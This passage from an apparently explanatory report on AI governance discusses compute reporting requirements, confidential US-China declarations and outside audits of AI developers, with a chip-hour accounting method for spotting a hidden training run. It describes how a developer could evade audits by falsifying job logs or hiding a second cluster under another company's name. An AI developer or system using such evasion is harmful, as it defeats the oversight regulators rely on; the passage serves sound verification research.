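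Republicans argued that the order hindered innovation, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports but had not finalized it. A new president can revoke a predecessor's order immediately on taking office, so a lasting requirement would need a law.

Confidential reports can include details that no company would put in a public filing. Baker and colleagues distinguish reports of who owns chips from reports of how the chips are used. Reports on use might have to cover models, training data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Ownership is less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A regulator could therefore start with reports of ownership and location.

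Scher and colleagues sketch a similar path for the United States and China. The two governments would start with limited declarations, then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centers. They would also notify each other before major training runs. Binding limits would come after both sides had practice with the reports.

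The public would see little of this information unless the law required disclosure. The IAEA protects the industrial secrets it learns but publishes regular reports, and an AI regulator could publish national totals that outsiders could compare with capital spending. The main drawbacks are that spies would want to steal the collected secrets and that whoever runs the agency would gain power. A report would also be only the company's own account. Scher and Thiergart thought that the American threshold for reporting data centers should be lower and that inspectors should check the reports.

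### Outside audits of developers

An auditor inside the company could look for the hidden run directly. The method resembles a financial audit, with hours of chip time in place of money:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours in the period) − hours in the log of jobs

Anthropic's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025 would supply about 2.9 billion H100e-hours over 100 days. The hidden run would use 240 million of them, or about 8%. An auditor who could count the chips and read the logs should easily notice a gap that large.

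The company would therefore have to fill the gap with false entries, for example by recording the training run as work serving users. In an illustration by Scher and Thiergart, chips work at 40% of their peak speed during training and 20% when serving users. A developer that slowed its training to match would need twice as many chips or twice as much time, so the 100-day run would take 200 days on the same chips. A company racing its rivals might find that too slow, but a state might accept it. To detect the false entries, the auditor would have to rerun samples of the recorded jobs and compare the results, which means handling the developer's code and models.

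Audits are expensive because of the access they require. METR's team spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic on a single question. A law could give auditors the right to the records that METR lacked and make them liable for careless work, as financial auditors are. It could also have a regulator assign auditors, so that developers did not choose their own. Developers would still reasonably object that every additional person who can read their code might steal it. Wasil and colleagues add that developers can change or hide software much more quickly than hardware, and that few people have the expertise to inspect it.

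An auditor can examine only the chips a developer admits to having. A developer that kept a second cluster under another company's name could pass every test of its logs. To find that cluster, the auditor would need delivery records from chipmakers and cloud providers.
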